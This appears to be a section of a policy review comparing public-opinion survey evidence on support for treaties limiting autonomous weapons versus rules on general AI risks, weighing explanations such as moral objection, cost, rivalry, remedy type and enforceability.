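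### Whom Americans would trust with powerful AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the research organization RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems on a ten-point scale, and 78% chose 6 or more, including 48% who chose 10. They then picked the institution they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI.

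The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who picked an option chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Someone who distrusts every institution on the list would answer "none of the above", though Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as a lack of opinion. Operating AI systems is also a much bigger job than inspecting them, so a person might want an international agency only to inspect them.

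The researchers also tested which attitudes were associated with each choice. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds of choosing an institution over "none of the above" for each extra point on a ten-point scale. An asterisk marks changes that chance could easily explain.

| Institution | Importance of monitoring AI | Concern about Chinese leadership in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | −4%* |
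| US government | +12% | +14% |
| Public-private partnership | +2%* | +4%* |
| Private firms | −9% | +11% |

People who cared more about monitoring tended to prefer multinational partnerships, while those who worried more about China tended to prefer the American government and American companies.

### A moral line against machines killing

If many people think a machine should never decide to kill, they have a reason to limit autonomous weapons that doesn't apply to chatbots or medical software. This objection should also affect attitudes towards lethal machines but not other military AI. The nine-country survey fits this well. Principled opposition was associated with lower ratings for the three lethal uses taken together (−0.08) and much lower ratings for the autonomous weapon (−0.17), but slightly higher ratings for the non-lethal uses (+0.04). In earlier Ipsos polls, opponents of the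 weapons also chose the moral objection most often.

However, more people endorse the principle of human control than apply it. On average, respondents in the nine countries gave 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but 4.5 to a weapon that would do so. In Spain the figures were 6.1 and 4.9. Some respondents may have assumed that a person controls a "defence system" in some way, for instance by switching it on. Others evidently make an exception when the machine is defending their side. Many Americans in the drone experiment similarly made an exception when the autonomous drone was safer for civilians.

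Moral objections to autonomous weapons can explain a large gap in support only if general AI arouses no comparable concern. The nine-country survey allows a rough check because it also asked the same people how much they agreed that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, and that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence. Average agreement was 5.4 and 5.3, respectively. Americans agreed more with the statement about existential threats (5.6 against 5.2), as did the French. Italians agreed much more with the one about weapons (5.7 against 4.9), as did Germans and, less strongly, Spaniards. In the other four countries, the two averages differed by about 0.1 points or less.

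The statement about autonomous weapons is a moral judgment and the one about general AI is a prediction, so equal scores don't mean equal concern. But the results may explain why support for treaties differs only slightly between the two even if people morally object to autonomous weapons, since fear of general AI gives them a different reason to want limits on it too.

### Concrete weapons and diffuse risks

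Support for general AI rules may be lower because a drone that picks its own targets is easy to picture, while even experts disagree about what a loss of control over AI would look like and whether it could happen. If so, people should find questions about general risk harder to answer than questions about weapons.

Respondents in the nine-country survey found the statement about existential threats easier to rate than the items about autonomous weapons. About 91% rated it, compared with 87% for the statement that autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable and 80% for the appropriateness of the autonomous weapon. More people rated the existential statement than the moral one in every country except Italy. Jungherr and colleagues argue that people know AI from everyday life and carry those impressions over to military uses, which they know much less about. AI in general may be a more concrete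 subject than autonomous weapons for someone who uses a chatbot every day and has never seen a military drone.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues provide better evidence for the explanation, because they asked the same people about AI in general and about particular uses. Each member of the public considered three uses from a set of six that included autonomous weapons. Although the public's attitudes varied little between subjects, support for government regulation was greater for uses such as autonomous weapons and software that predicts crime. Crime-prediction software doesn't kill anyone, so moral opposition to machines killing can't be the whole reason some uses attract more support for regulation than others.

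The two topics were introduced very differently. Before the questions about AI in general, respondents read about spam filters, factory work and the diagnosis of skin cancer, with no mention of any danger. The text about weapons described benefits for national security and for soldiers but also warned of a "reckless arms race". Support for regulating general AI might have been as high if its introduction had also included a warning.

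Vividness clearly affects how well a message works. Extinction came last when Americans ranked themes by how much each would move them to act, and the Hugging Face incident appeared to make a loss of control more believable in focus groups. But these findings concern how to get people's attention, and neither study varied the subject of a treaty. A concrete example plausibly strengthens support for rules on either autonomous weapons or general AI risks, but there is little sign that the public finds general AI risk too vague to have an opinion about.

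### The price of general rules

Rules covering every powerful AI system might delay medicines, raise costs or slow economic growth, while a ban on autonomous weapons would leave civilian technology mostly unaffected. If this explains the difference in support, the people who expect the most benefit from AI should be the least willing to regulate it.

The 2021 American survey suggests the opposite. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and those in analytical jobs expected to gain more from AI and were also more likely to want it carefully managed and regulated. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit and were less supportive of both AI's use and government regulation of it. Attitudes to government probably matter more here than calculations about growth.

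Comparisons between countries don't support the explanation much either. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the weak preference for safety over innovation in China and India to a desire for growth driven by technology. If that desire reduced support for regulating AI, both countries should rank low, but only India does, and China ranks highest. Chinese respondents may see regulation as a way to direct development rather than a threat to growth.

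Arguments about the cost of regulation did lower support in most of the policy areas that Gallego and Kuo tested, and far fewer Americans choose to halt AI development when they can choose safety standards instead. These results show that people prefer cheaper AI rules to more expensive ones. A weapons treaty has drawbacks too, which people may see as soldiers' deaths or lost military advantage, but no study found compares these with the cost of regulating AI.

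### Rivalry between states

A country that gives up autonomous weapons while its rivals build them could lose a war. Fear of rivals should therefore reduce support for limiting these weapons, which would shrink the difference in support or even reverse it.

Rivalry seems to make people only modestly more willing to use military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less rated military AI as more appropriate. Each additional point of trust on the seven-point scale was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower, which amounts to a difference of only about 0.3 points between complete distrust and complete trust. Trust in China had no detectable association with the rating in any country, including Taiwan, where the threat from China is most concrete. In the experiment summarized by the Peace Research Center Prague, whether the enemy was an aggressive state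 or a terrorist group made no significant difference, although only a state is likely to be a rival in an arms race.

News of other countries' weapons programmes made Americans more willing to arm but did not lower their support for international cooperation. The evidence therefore does not establish that rivalry weakens support for limits.

Rivalry also affects attitudes toward regulating general AI. In the RAND survey, 72% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Sargent and colleagues suggest that tensions may have to ease before Americans accept oversight by institutions outside the United States. Their estimates only partly support this. People who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government, but they weren't clearly less likely to choose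 a multinational partnership over no institution at all. Each additional point of concern raised the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by about 20%.

Lundgren and Tallberg compare the lack of enthusiasm for international rules in China and the United States to attitudes toward trade and environmental policy, where a country's competitive position also shapes opinion. The pattern extends beyond military AI. If rivalry makes people in both countries more cautious about every international agreement on AI, it may lower support for both treaties and do little to explain why one has more support than the other.

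### The remedy instead of the subject

A "ban on killer robots" and "AI safety standards" differ in both the subject they cover and the remedy they propose. People may respond mostly to the remedy. If so, support for regulating the same subject should vary widely with the remedy proposed, while similar remedies should receive similar support whether they apply to weapons or to AI in general.

This is the best supported of the six explanations. The two Maryland treaties had similar inspections and similar support, whereas a temporary ban on more powerful AI lost two thirds of its support when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. In the 2021 survey, Americans strongly favoured "careful management" of AI but were less supportive of government regulation. A sample of 425 students in computing and related fields was keener than the public on careful management but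 no keener on government regulation. Respondents evidently distinguished between whether AI should be managed and who should manage it. The RAND survey has a similar pattern, with overwhelming support for oversight but much less agreement on which institution should provide it.

However, the size of these differences depends partly on which remedies researchers compare. A halt to AI development is much more restrictive than a safety standard, so lower support for a halt is unsurprising. A fairer test would use remedies that differ equally in strictness for autonomous weapons and for general AI risks, but that equivalence is hard to define.

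A general dislike of bans also can't explain the difference, since the Maryland weapons treaty was a ban and people supported it. What people would lose under a ban depends on what it prohibits. The weapons treaty would have left most uses of AI alone, while a halt to more powerful AI would delay whatever benefits people expect from it. The type of policy and its subject therefore can't be treated as independent, and some of the support for banning autonomous weapons may exist because most people think they would lose little.

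### Whether the rules would work, and who would enforce them

People may support international rules for problems that countries can't solve alone, provided they expect the rules to work and trust whoever enforces them. This could favour either a treaty on autonomous weapons or one on general AI risks. Autonomous weapons are designed to be used across borders, but soldiers can hide the software from inspectors. The large data centres that powerful AI needs are easier to find, though a trained model is easy to copy.

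Several results fit the idea that people consider what would work, such as the preference for broad, enforceable agreements and the extra support for international rules on warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people in Brazil slightly preferred to have technology firms, rather than the government, write the rules. They link this to earlier findings that people turn to other bodies where states are less able to govern complex technology.

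Expected effectiveness might also explain why respondents in the experiment by Gallego and colleagues worried most about weapons and jobs but preferred agreements that protect user data. The researchers suggest that people may consider governance more effective for privacy. Someone could be very afraid of autonomous weapons and still doubt that armies would obey an agreement. This explanation is a guess, since the published results don't include how well respondents expected each agreement to work.

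The evidence on trust is mixed. Americans who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. They might have wanted an overseer that would take the job seriously, or they might already have favored international cooperation. In the seven countries studied by Lundgren and Tallberg, neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted whether people thought AI requires regulation. Distrust may therefore affect whom people choose as a regulator more than whether they want regulation. RAND asked only about overseers for AI, so there is no comparable measure of whom Americans would trust to inspect armies for autonomous weapons.

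### Why a small gap can hide large effects

Some of these influences widen the gap in support, and others narrow it. Suppose the moral line adds 8 points to support for a weapons treaty, doubts about whether armies would comply take away 6, and disagreement among experts takes 2 points from support for an AI treaty. The weapons treaty would then be 4 points ahead (8 − 6 + 2). It would also be 4 points ahead if the moral line added 4 points and nothing else had any effect. These two cases look the same in a survey that reports only the gap, so a small gap doesn't mean that the moral line is unimportant.

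O’Shaughnessy and colleagues found that conservatives were less supportive than others of AI in general but more supportive of autonomous weapons. In the Maryland survey, however, Republican support was 6 points higher for the weapons treaty than for the AI treaty, the opposite of what those attitudes might suggest. Reluctance to regulate private business could have outweighed their greater acceptance of the weapons, although the survey didn't test this.

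Regressions can't settle why support differs, because they describe which answers go together in one survey. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that expecting benefits from AI makes people support its use, but acknowledged that models with different assumptions about cause and effect can fit the same data. In the nine-country survey, admiring military technology may have led some people to say that AI benefits society. The listed benefits also included helping governments manage crises, which resembles some of the military uses for which it was supposed to predict support.

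An experiment could test an explanation more directly by changing one belief at a time. For example, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that inspectors can reliably detect cheating, then ask each person about either a weapons treaty or an AI treaty. If the information raised support for the weapons treaty by 10 points and for the AI treaty by 2, doubts about compliance would have been reducing support for the weapons treaty more. Similar experiments could tell respondents how much a treaty would slow economic growth, or present the moral argument that the Maryland survey left out.
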